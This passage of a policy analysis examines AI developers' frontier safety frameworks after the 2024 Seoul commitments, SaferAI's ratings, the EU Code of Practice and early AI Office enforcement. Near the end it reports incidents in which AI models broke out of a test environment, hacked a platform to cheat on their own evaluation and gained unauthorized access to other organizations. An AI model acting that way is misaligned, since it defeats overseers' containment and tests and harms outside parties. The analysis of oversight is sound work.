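Overseers who see only documents reward companies for form as much as they reward governments. Overload also affects small teams in both. But companies differ from states in ways that matter for the argument.

Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge that customers in open markets demand, recognize and pay for real innovation, whereas a police force has no rivals. A company that only imitated a good chatbot would soon lose its customers. Competition promotes safety only where customers can see it and care about it. A business may well reject a model that leaks its data, but the possible victims of a biological attack are mostly not the developer's customers, and a buyer can't judge that risk by using the product.

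Companies can change much faster than governments. Pritchett and colleagues calculate that Haiti would need about 14 years to reach the government effectiveness of a median developing country, even if it improved at the pace of the 20 fastest improvers. A developer with money can hire a competent team in a year or two if the specialists exist, or buy a company that has one, so its prolonged lack of capacity is harder to excuse than a poor state's.

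A government that can't police its cities must still have a police force, but a company that can't meet a safety mandate can withdraw its product or close. Donors also pay governments to adopt the right institutional forms, while regulators mostly threaten to penalize companies that lack them. How a company responds to that threat depends on what its other options cost.

### A small model of the company's choice

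This illustrative model uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. A company chooses the cheapest of three options for one year. Real safety practice costs R, which is low if the company already has the people and high if it doesn't. Withdrawing the product costs 40. Writing documents without the practice costs 1, but the regulator has a 0.25 chance of detecting this and imposing a penalty F, so the expected cost is 1 + 0.25 × F.

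| Company | Cost of practice (R) | Penalty (F) | Cost of paper | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 10 | 20 | 6 | Paper |
| Able | 10 | 60 | 16 | Practice |
| Unable | 100 | 60 | 16 | Paper |
| Unable | 100 | 200 | 51 | Withdrawal |
| Unable, with help | 12 | 20 | 6 | Paper |
| Unable, with help | 12 | 60 | 16 | Practice |

Raising the penalty from 20 to 60 works as lawmakers intend for the able company, because paperwork then costs more than doing the work. The unable company still chooses paperwork, which costs it 16, compared with 40 for withdrawing and 100 for real practice. A penalty of 200 makes it withdraw instead. No penalty can make it adopt real practice, because withdrawing always costs less.

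If outside help, such as borrowed evaluators, cut the unable company's cost of practice from 100 to 12, the company would do the work at a penalty of 60, because paperwork would cost it 16. At a penalty of 20, paperwork would cost only 6, so the company would turn the help down or accept it and leave it unused. In this case, neither help nor enforcement is enough alone. The help also has to be substantial. Cutting the cost of practice to 30 would change nothing at a penalty of 60, because paperwork would still be cheaper.

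Withdrawing a model may be the right result if the company can't tell whether the model is dangerous, and it is close to what the Seoul signatories promised. But if the model is harmless, the public loses a useful product and there is less competition in the market. A company might also withdraw a model from one country and sell it in another.

The model treats the chance of detection as fixed, which is doubtful because a company can pay for paper that is harder to detect. Suppose a consultant charges 5 for a polished framework, which lowers the chance of detection to 0.05. At a penalty of 60, the expected cost of polished paper is 8, so both the able company and the company with help go back to paper. Raising the penalty to 200 increases that cost to 15, which restores practice at both companies, but the unable company without help now prefers polished paper to withdrawal. Better inspection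 would instead raise the chance of detection. If a regulator caught plain paper three times in four, its expected cost would be 16 at a penalty of 20, the same as if the penalty were tripled.

The cost of practice also falls with experience. Suppose the unable company would pay 100 in its first year of real testing, while it hired and made mistakes, and 12 in each later year. Over ten years, practice would cost 208, while plain paper would cost 160 at a penalty of 60 and 260 at a penalty of 100. At the higher penalty, a company that planned ten years ahead would start building a team even without help. This weakens the claim that penalties can't create capacity, at least for companies with money and patience. A start-up with two years of funding would still choose paper at the higher penalty, because it would pay 52 for paper over those two years and 112 for practice.

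## The safety frameworks published after the 2024 Seoul commitments

No regulator can fine a company for breaking the commitments it made in Seoul in May 2024, so a signatory that did nothing risked only embarrassment. The commitments therefore show how developers respond to the weakest kind of mandate, a public pledge. Most signatories published a framework, and outside raters have compared these frameworks closely enough for us to ask whether the thin ones come from companies that lack capacity.

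### What the signatories promised

Signatories promised to set risk thresholds and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below them. They also made commitments that take expertise to meet. According to the text in AGORA, companies agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which their models would pose an intolerable risk. They also agreed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and to monitor how close each model is to a threshold. Under a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A framework that rules out only "unacceptable risk" therefore does not meet the commitments, even if the company published it on time.

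The signatories had about nine months, until the Paris summit in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. They promised "sufficient resources", but the text contains no definition of "sufficient" and no request for figures. It allows for inexperience, because companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. A developer with no evaluators could have stayed within the spirit of the text by publishing a plan, with dates, for hiring some.

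The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models are well behind can argue that it has nothing to test yet, although it still promised to publish a framework. Several signatories are not at the frontier, which makes the thin documents harder to judge.

### Who published and who did not

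Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined the original 16 signatories, bringing the total to 20. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed 12 published frameworks as of December 2025, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

IBM summarized its existing AI governance practices and included no framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another device and are much smaller than frontier models. Both companies could have afforded to do more, but neither is known for frontier models, so they may have just described the work they do.

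The remaining six had published no framework: 01.AI, MiniMax, Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 3, 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had none, nearly 16 months after the deadline. It does not grade the other four.

Neither Mistral nor Z.ai is short of technical talent. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) when it came out in June 2026. On October 6, Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and described it as the best open model for several kinds of business work, including cybersecurity. It released the model for download later that month (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026).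 A company that can measure a model's cybersecurity skills well enough to advertise them could probably also run some tests of whether the model helps attackers. Testing for biological risk takes different people, so a lack of those tests would be easier to understand.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, which suggests the company is unwilling more than unable to produce a safety framework. But Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework, so it may have one that the public hasn't seen.

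Z.ai's case is harder to interpret. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules that Chinese developers already follow. Providers of chatbots and similar services that could sway public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, and a recommended national standard lists 31 categories of risk to check. Most of these categories concern content, discrimination and individual rights, and the rules don't yet require a framework for catastrophic risks. A Chinese company may reasonably assign its compliance staff to binding rules before a foreign pledge. It may also test without publishing, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly did for self-replication and cyberattacks. Z.ai's chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence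 until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, so indifference to severe risk is not an obvious explanation either.

A lack of evaluators can't by itself explain a missing framework, since a lawyer can write one from a template. If the pressure to publish is strong, we should expect companies without capacity to publish boilerplate. The six missing frameworks therefore suggest that the pressure on some signatories was too weak to produce even that. A missing framework at least doesn't mislead anyone about the company's safety practice.

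### How SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks

The most detailed comparison of the published documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which makes 780 separate scores, each with a written reason. The criteria adapt practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They fall into four groups of equal weight:

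- Risk identification covers which dangers a company considers and how it thinks they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and which thresholds it sets.
- Risk treatment covers its safeguards and whether it checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% on one it partly addresses and 100% on one where its treatment could hardly be better. Commitments worded "we may" score lower than those worded "we will", so the study comes close to measuring boilerplate directly. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

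| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
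| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a framework would get if it combined the best provision any of the 12 companies has adopted on each criterion. It is 54%, three times the median. Each of these provisions already appears in some company's framework, so a developer can't easily claim that any of them is impossible to write. But no company has tried to carry out all of them at once, and the combined workload might overwhelm a team that could manage any one of them.

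SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach, so the low scores do not mean that the companies are doing a fifth of what safety requires. The differences between companies are more informative than the absolute scores. The ranking also depends on what a rater counts. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings because its framework has firmer wording and more explicit threat scenarios. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do outside their frameworks, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta scored 5%.

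SaferAI's study scores what companies write in their safety frameworks, which can understate or overstate what they do. A company that tests carefully but whose lawyers keep firm commitments out of its framework would score badly. xAI, by contrast, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. Companies also earn credit for having a provision, regardless of its quality. A threshold set too high to catch anything still counts, and a promise of outside audits earns credit even if the auditors are incompetent.

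### The three lowest scorers beside the highest

The 12 frameworks total more than 100 pages, but their commitments are a better basis for comparison than their length. Amazon's framework, for example, has nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards it uses, and scores 74% on that part but only 18% overall. The table below uses *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* to compare the three lowest-scoring frameworks with version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which scored highest.

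| | Cohere (8%) | Naver (10%) | Magic (11%) | Anthropic (34%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | Loss of control, and misuse such as biochemical weapons | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication, possibly biological weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated AI research, cyberattacks |
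| Capability thresholds | None | None | Illustrative levels | Thresholds tied to required safeguards |
| When to test | No schedule | Every three months, or when performance grows sixfold | Detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models | At fixed intervals and as computing power grows |
| Security of model weights | Yes | None | Yes | Yes, with detailed measures |
| People and bodies named | Chief scientist, with authority from the chief executive | Working group, Future AI Center, board or its risk committee | An internal team to build and run tests | Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive, board, outside trust |

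Cohere sells language models to businesses, and its framework mostly covers risks that a business customer would worry about. Cohere deliberately leaves out autonomous and self-replicating AI, saying that studies of how likely such abilities are to emerge and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". It excludes radiological and nuclear risks for the same reason.

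Unlike boilerplate, this is a judgment that readers can dispute. Cohere is right that the methods are immature, but weak evidence about a danger doesn't show that the danger is small. Having promised to look for severe risks, Cohere might have said what evidence would change its mind. SaferAI gave it no more than 10% for explaining its exclusions, even though most of the 12 companies give no explanation. SaferAI also gave Cohere the highest score of any company for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, so whoever wrote the framework evidently knew something about risk assessment. Cohere's 0% for testing dangerous capabilities is harder to attribute to its judgment about autonomy, because it also leaves out tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons.

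Naver has the opposite strengths and weaknesses from a laboratory of researchers. Its framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee, for which it scored 90%, level with OpenAI and far above everyone else. It also has one of the most definite testing schedules. But it sets no capability thresholds and describes no protection for model weights. The board would receive a test result every three months without having agreed beforehand which results should concern it. A company with experienced managers and few AI safety specialists would tend to write this kind of document, but so might a company that wanted to avoid committing itself.

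Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, describes four threats with illustrative levels of capability but postpones the harder work of detailed testing. It promises those tests, with expert advice, before it deploys frontier coding models. This is arguably a sensible design for a company without a frontier model, and METR offers a sample framework for companies in that position. But Magic would need to find evaluators just when it was in a hurry to release its best product.

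### Whether a lack of capacity explains the scores

The three lowest scores went to Cohere, Magic and Naver, all much smaller than Google or Microsoft. If size had no influence, the two start-ups, Cohere and Magic, would both land in the bottom three only about one time in 22. But neither is among the leaders in model capabilities, so having less need for a detailed framework would explain their scores just as well as a staff shortage would. A staff shortage explains Naver's score less well, because Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine and can afford specialists.

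Among the higher-scoring companies, wealth explains very little of the difference in scores. NVIDIA, one of the richest companies in the world, scored 16%, only five percentage points more than Magic. Amazon and Microsoft scored 18%. Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored highest, have had staff working on these policies for years, and specialized staff are part of a developer's capacity. But they may have hired those staff because they took the risks more seriously than other companies did, in which case their willingness to act led them to build that capacity.

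The governance scores are the best evidence against incapacity as an explanation. Naming an executive responsible for AI risk doesn't require hiring biologists, yet eight of the 12 companies score 0% on it. Seven score 0% on internal audit, including Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA, which almost certainly have internal auditors for their finances. All 12 score 0% on a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. A company could make that promise in one sentence and keep it by not altering the evaluators' reports.

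The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points, compared with 22 for risk analysis. SaferAI's study suggests that governance may have an adoption problem, because companies don't take up good practices that already exist, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem, because nobody has good practices to copy. For example, no company states the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. None scores above 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting fewer than 1% of attacks through. A company could easily set that target, but it would struggle to show that 1% was low enough.

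A lack of authority, which is one kind of incapacity, could still explain some of the missing governance provisions. The people who draft a framework often can't bind the chief executive. A safety team may know exactly what an independent risk officer should do but lack the authority to create the position, and neither money nor borrowed experts would give it that authority.

#### The case of G42

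G42, of Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, above Google DeepMind at 20% and Microsoft at 18%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. G42 promises yearly external audits and a governance board with four named offices, including the head of technology risk and the general counsel. It was the only company with a full management committee for AI risk, for which it scored 90%.

This result could support the incapacity explanation. G42, a company outside the leading group, received expert help and produced one of the three best documents, so others may have lacked only the expertise. But G42's lead over Google DeepMind comes entirely from governance. Averaged over the other three groups of criteria, G42 scores about 20% and Google DeepMind about 23%. The help seems to have made the most difference where a company can follow established practice from other industries.

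SaferAI also rated G42's framework, which it had helped to write, using criteria from its own earlier work. It discloses its role and publishes the reasons for every score so that others can check them. Still, a framework written with advice from the people who set the criteria is likely to do well on them. If we replace G42's governance score with the median of 20%, its total falls to about 20%, level with Google DeepMind and still above the overall median, so a generous rating wouldn't account for the whole result.

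The larger doubt is whether G42 follows its framework. A company without a frontier model can promise a lot because it may not have to keep those promises for years. SaferAI's study raises this possibility after finding that 16 of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. The G42 case is good evidence that outside experts can improve a framework. To show that the experts also improved safety practice, G42 would have to publish the audits it promised, or at least let outsiders see the tests.

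#### Frameworks that became vaguer

Some companies' earlier frameworks were more specific than their current ones. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils involved in safety decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 also described a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 compares the pace only with "historical rates". OpenAI's current framework omits an early version's promise of a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. xAI dropped thresholds that had appeared in a draft.

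Incapacity is a poor explanation for these changes, because a company knows the names of its own councils. The reasons may be innocent. Councils are renamed or merged, and a threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Fear of liability is another possible reason. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, the same month California's governor signed SB 53, which sets fines for companies that break their own frameworks. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and according to SaferAI's study, practice inside the companies may not have changed at all. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell why the companies made the changes.

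### Newer frameworks and ratings in 2026

SaferAI scored earlier versions of these frameworks. METR's current index, *Published company policies*, lists Anthropic's policy at version 3.4, five versions after the one SaferAI scored. Google DeepMind and Meta also published new versions in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute observed that the leading companies' frameworks became more complete as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, although some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

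The institute's panel of seven experts graded nine companies on their safety frameworks in July 2026. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Mistral and DeepSeek failed. Z.ai and Alibaba had not published a framework but each received a D-, largely because the reviewers gave weight to Chinese regulation. The five companies with frameworks rank in the same order as in SaferAI's ratings, except that Google DeepMind and Meta are swapped.

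Meta's new framework is more specific about cyberattacks than about chemical and biological weapons. It ties cyber risk levels to performance on sets of test challenges, but for chemical and biological weapons it discloses no performance thresholds and calls for more work with trusted researchers. Computers can mark most cyber tests automatically, whereas biological tests need scarce experts and better methods. Meta is well funded and presumably as willing to be specific about one risk as the other, so the difference is consistent with a shortage of methods making parts of the framework vague. Meta might also be withholding biological details because they are dangerous.

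The institute found that the companies with the most capacity, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their limits. In some cases a pause now depends on what competitors do, an exception the Seoul text does not include. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment in version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026, and explained its reasons at length, as the Seoul text requires of a company that changes its approach. The reviewers were not persuaded and called such changes a "moving goalpost". These companies have the staff to test their models and could afford to delay one, so competition explains the retreat better than a lack of capacity does.

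Many signatories also published their frameworks before fully implementing them. More than a year after the Paris deadline, the institute listed the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being implemented. It listed Meta's and Anthropic's as substantially implemented, basing Anthropic's listing on the company's own answer to a survey.

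## The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models and the worry about box-ticking

Many companies that signed the Seoul commitments also have legal duties in the EU. The EU includes capacity in what it asks of developers. A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promises to give the people who manage its risks the resources they need.

### Two tiers of duty

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. Article 53 applies to the provider of any such model. With some exemptions for open-source models, the provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Most of this is record-keeping, which takes effort but doesn't require expertise in fields such as biology.

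Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers of these models must also evaluate them (including by attacking their safeguards), reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These additional duties require scarce evaluators and security engineers.

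The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these extra duties. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold so that the duties remain limited to frontier models.

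### What the safety chapter requires

The safety chapter is one of three in the Code and the only one written for models with systemic risk. A signatory works through most of its ten commitments before it puts a model on the market:

1. It writes a framework. For each of the main risks it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and it estimates when a future model will exceed the highest level so far.
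2. It identifies the risks. Every signatory must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people.
3. It analyzes each risk by running evaluations, tracing how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation. If they aren't, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the analysis.
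5. It protects the model's weights against insiders and against outside attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.
6. It sends the AI Office a model report, which explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would fail.

After release, the provider keeps monitoring the model and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved.

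A signatory could not leave biological weapons and loss of control out of its framework, as Cohere did after Seoul, or set no capability thresholds, as Naver did. The forty-engineer company's sentence about "industry benchmarks and red-teaming" would not be enough either, because a model report must contain all the relevant evaluation results, an account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

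A signatory must also check at least every 12 months whether it followed its own framework, and record any departures and the reasons for them. Meyer and Rowan found organizations avoiding this kind of record. A careless company can still report no departures, but it must keep notes of its key safety decisions in case the AI Office asks for them.

Some of the wording is loose enough that a risk estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". The public may also learn little, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside raters like SaferAI can't score documents that only the AI Office receives in full.

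### Measure 8.2 and the duty to have capacity

Commitment 8 is about the people who manage risk. Measure 8.1 divides their responsibility into four roles: overseeing the process, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must see that the people in these roles get resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". There are four kinds:

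- human resources
- financial resources
- access to information and knowledge
- computational resources

Taken alone, this measure is hardly easier to check than the "sufficient resources" that companies promised in Seoul. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and it sets no minimum budget or headcount. A board could approve a small safety budget, record the vote in its minutes and claim to have met the measure.

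An appendix on evaluation teams sets measurable criteria for part of the duty. Each team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk it is testing for. Signs of this expertise are a PhD or recognized publications, having designed a well-regarded evaluation, or three years of relevant work. The team also needs adequate computing power and engineering support, access to a version of the model with few safeguards, and enough time. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as suitable in most cases. The model report must describe the access and resources the team received.

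Suppose the forty-engineer company had a covered model and assigned three evaluators to each of the four mandatory risks for 20 days. That would take 240 working days, little more than one employee's working year. The company could probably afford that much labor, but it would struggle to get people who understand pathogens, network intrusion, deceptive AI and propaganda, all in the weeks before a launch. An official could detect a shortfall by asking who the evaluators were, what they had tested before and how many days they had with the model.

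A company can also treat these criteria as boxes to tick. It might hire a plant geneticist who has a doctorate but has never tested a model, and have her work on the model alone for 20 days. It would still have hired someone, though, whereas a company that made up a team would plainly be lying.

Signatories must normally bring in outside evaluators. A company that searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and justify its decision in the model report. This is a fair way to deal with a shortage of evaluators, though a company could abuse it by offering terms that no evaluator would accept.

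The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines how providers should interpret Commitment 8. It draws on the wording and purpose of the commitment's three measures and on practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It provides a detailed checklist only for that measure, and a list of priorities for Measure 8.2.

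The checklist may do some good. Most companies in SaferAI's comparison had named no executive responsible for AI risk, and a checklist makes that kind of omission easy to spot. Yet filling the roles is also the part of Commitment 8 that a company can most easily do only on paper, since a board can appoint a head of risk in one meeting and give her no staff.

### What smaller providers may leave out

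EU law counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and stays under a limit on either turnover or assets. The Code gives the same relief to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees.

| Subject | Provision for smaller providers |
|---|---|
| Compliance in general | "Simplified ways of compliance" should be possible where proportionate |
| Model report | Less detail, "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints" |
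| Oversight of risk | "An individual member" of the supervisory board may take the main responsibility, in place of a committee |
| Assurance | The supervisory board periodically assesses the process itself, for example by approving the yearly review |
| Outside evaluators, before and after release | The AI Office "may provide support or resources" to a provider that contacts it |

Most of this relief concerns reports and committees. A small provider still has to run state-of-the-art evaluations with qualified teams, which is the duty it is least able to meet. Shorter reports save time, which matters if a company's only security engineers have to write them, but they also give the AI Office less information about the companies most likely to lack evaluators. Only the last provision would add capacity, and the word "may" means no provider can count on it.

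Few companies are likely to be both small and covered, but it is possible. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, then 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A start-up with venture funding and a few dozen employees can pay that. Magic would be a candidate if it trained a large enough model. And because the limits on turnover and assets are alternatives, a laboratory with no revenue and billions in the bank also counts as small. Company size is therefore a rough guide to capacity. (The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, reach many more small companies.)

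A small developer behind the frontier may benefit more from a rule open to companies of any size. The rule lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on simple benchmarks and the developer foresees no materially different route to harm. The developer must know the reference model thoroughly, including its weights, so the rule suits a company that is updating its own model or building on a well-documented open one.

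### Two opposite complaints about the rules

Detailed process rules can reduce safety to a series of yes-or-no questions. Measure 8.1 is the most likely example, because under the Code a provider is presumed to have met it by filling the listed roles in the prescribed way. An official could confirm that a company has a risk committee, a responsible executive and an internal auditor without learning whether anyone there could run an uplift trial. Bromley and Powell described this gap between practice and purpose.

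*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about process rules even when a company follows them sincerely. The study, partly funded by Microsoft, covers four regulatory regimes, including the AI Act. All take a similar approach, in which a company identifies risks, puts safeguards in place, watches for failures and corrects them. This works only if people can foresee what the technology will do, and Reed and colleagues doubt this is possible when an AI chooses its own means to a goal. They write mainly about companies that use AI, but developers have the same difficulty foreseeing loss of control.

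Other critics think the rules leave too much open. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers still largely decide what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and which justifications are adequate. She points to OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could do the task but was unwilling.

The way a provider counts refusals can determine whether a model is released. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 30% if they count as failures. With a threshold of 50%, only the first method would stop the release. OpenAI chose this more cautious method and disclosed it, and Martino Lena accepts that the choice is defensible. She objects that no rule obliges providers to present such decisions as judgments that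 others can contest. She adds that extra experts would not help, because they would still grade the model by the provider's standards. If she is right, even a developer with all the capacity it needs could produce a thorough report that does little to establish whether its model is safe.

The Code's glossary gives her argument some support. It defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers" as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The "state of the art" must go beyond that, but officials would still start from what the companies accept. This resembles the legal endogeneity that Edelman found in discrimination law.

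The two complaints apply to different provisions, and the problems they describe affect different companies. A developer without expertise is better off with precise rules, because it can arrange 20 days of testing without advice but can't recognize a "state-of-the-art" evaluation unless it employs someone who follows the research. Open wording mostly benefits skilled companies, which can use it to run a better test than any official had thought of or to pick the definition that makes their model look good.

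### Checking the paper against the model

The EU answers both complaints by saying that it no longer has to rely on what a provider tells it. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

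If a company reports a low score on a biology test, the AI Office could start with the five random examples in the model report. If 20% of the low-scoring answers were refusals that the company had marked as failures, five examples drawn from those answers would include at least one refusal about 67% of the time. If only 5% were refusals, the chance would be about 23%. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more examples, and 60 would raise that 23% chance to about 95%. An official who found such refusals could then have the model tested again with its safeguards removed.

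This kind of checking gives providers little reason to polish boilerplate, because better wording doesn't change how the model performs. But it depends on the AI Office having people who can read the answers and run the tests. In an open letter whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties still rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power, according to Uuk (2026) in the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

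### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

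Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission did not ask every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company for not answering.

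Two incidents soon took up much of the AI Office's attention. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three other organizations. According to a Euronews report summarized in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

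By late November the Commission had asked both companies to report every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices. Its panel of independent scientists contributed some of the questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk noted.

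The law may not cover these cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Code's safety chapter does cover development before release, and it requires signatories to isolate their models in sandboxes. But the Code is voluntary, and it may not extend what the Commission can enforce under the Act.

The AI Office is itself short of staff. Its AI safety unit had 36 people in July, by Stan's account, and about 40 in the autumn. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. They praised the staff but said that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments in frontier AI. They advised the office to copy the UK AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff more than government usually does, hires them quickly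 and sends recruiters to California.

If 40 people supervise 5 to 15 providers, there are about three to eight people for each. That might be enough to examine a few models closely, especially with outside contractors. If the compute threshold came to cover 50 providers, there would be less than one person for each, and the AI Office would be under pressure to check documents against a list.

Critics also object to the pace. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving technology. The *New York Times* found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. But four months is a short time to investigate a large company, and the AI Office has also used that time to open channels for complaints and whistleblowers and to appoint a lead scientific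 adviser.

### No published finding of empty compliance

As of early December 2026, the Commission had published no finding that a provider's safety framework or model report was empty and had announced no fine under these rules. The fear of box-ticking under Article 55 is therefore based on the wording of the Code, experience in other fields and the frameworks that companies published after Seoul. Nobody outside the companies and the AI Office has been able to compare the full reports with the tests behind them.

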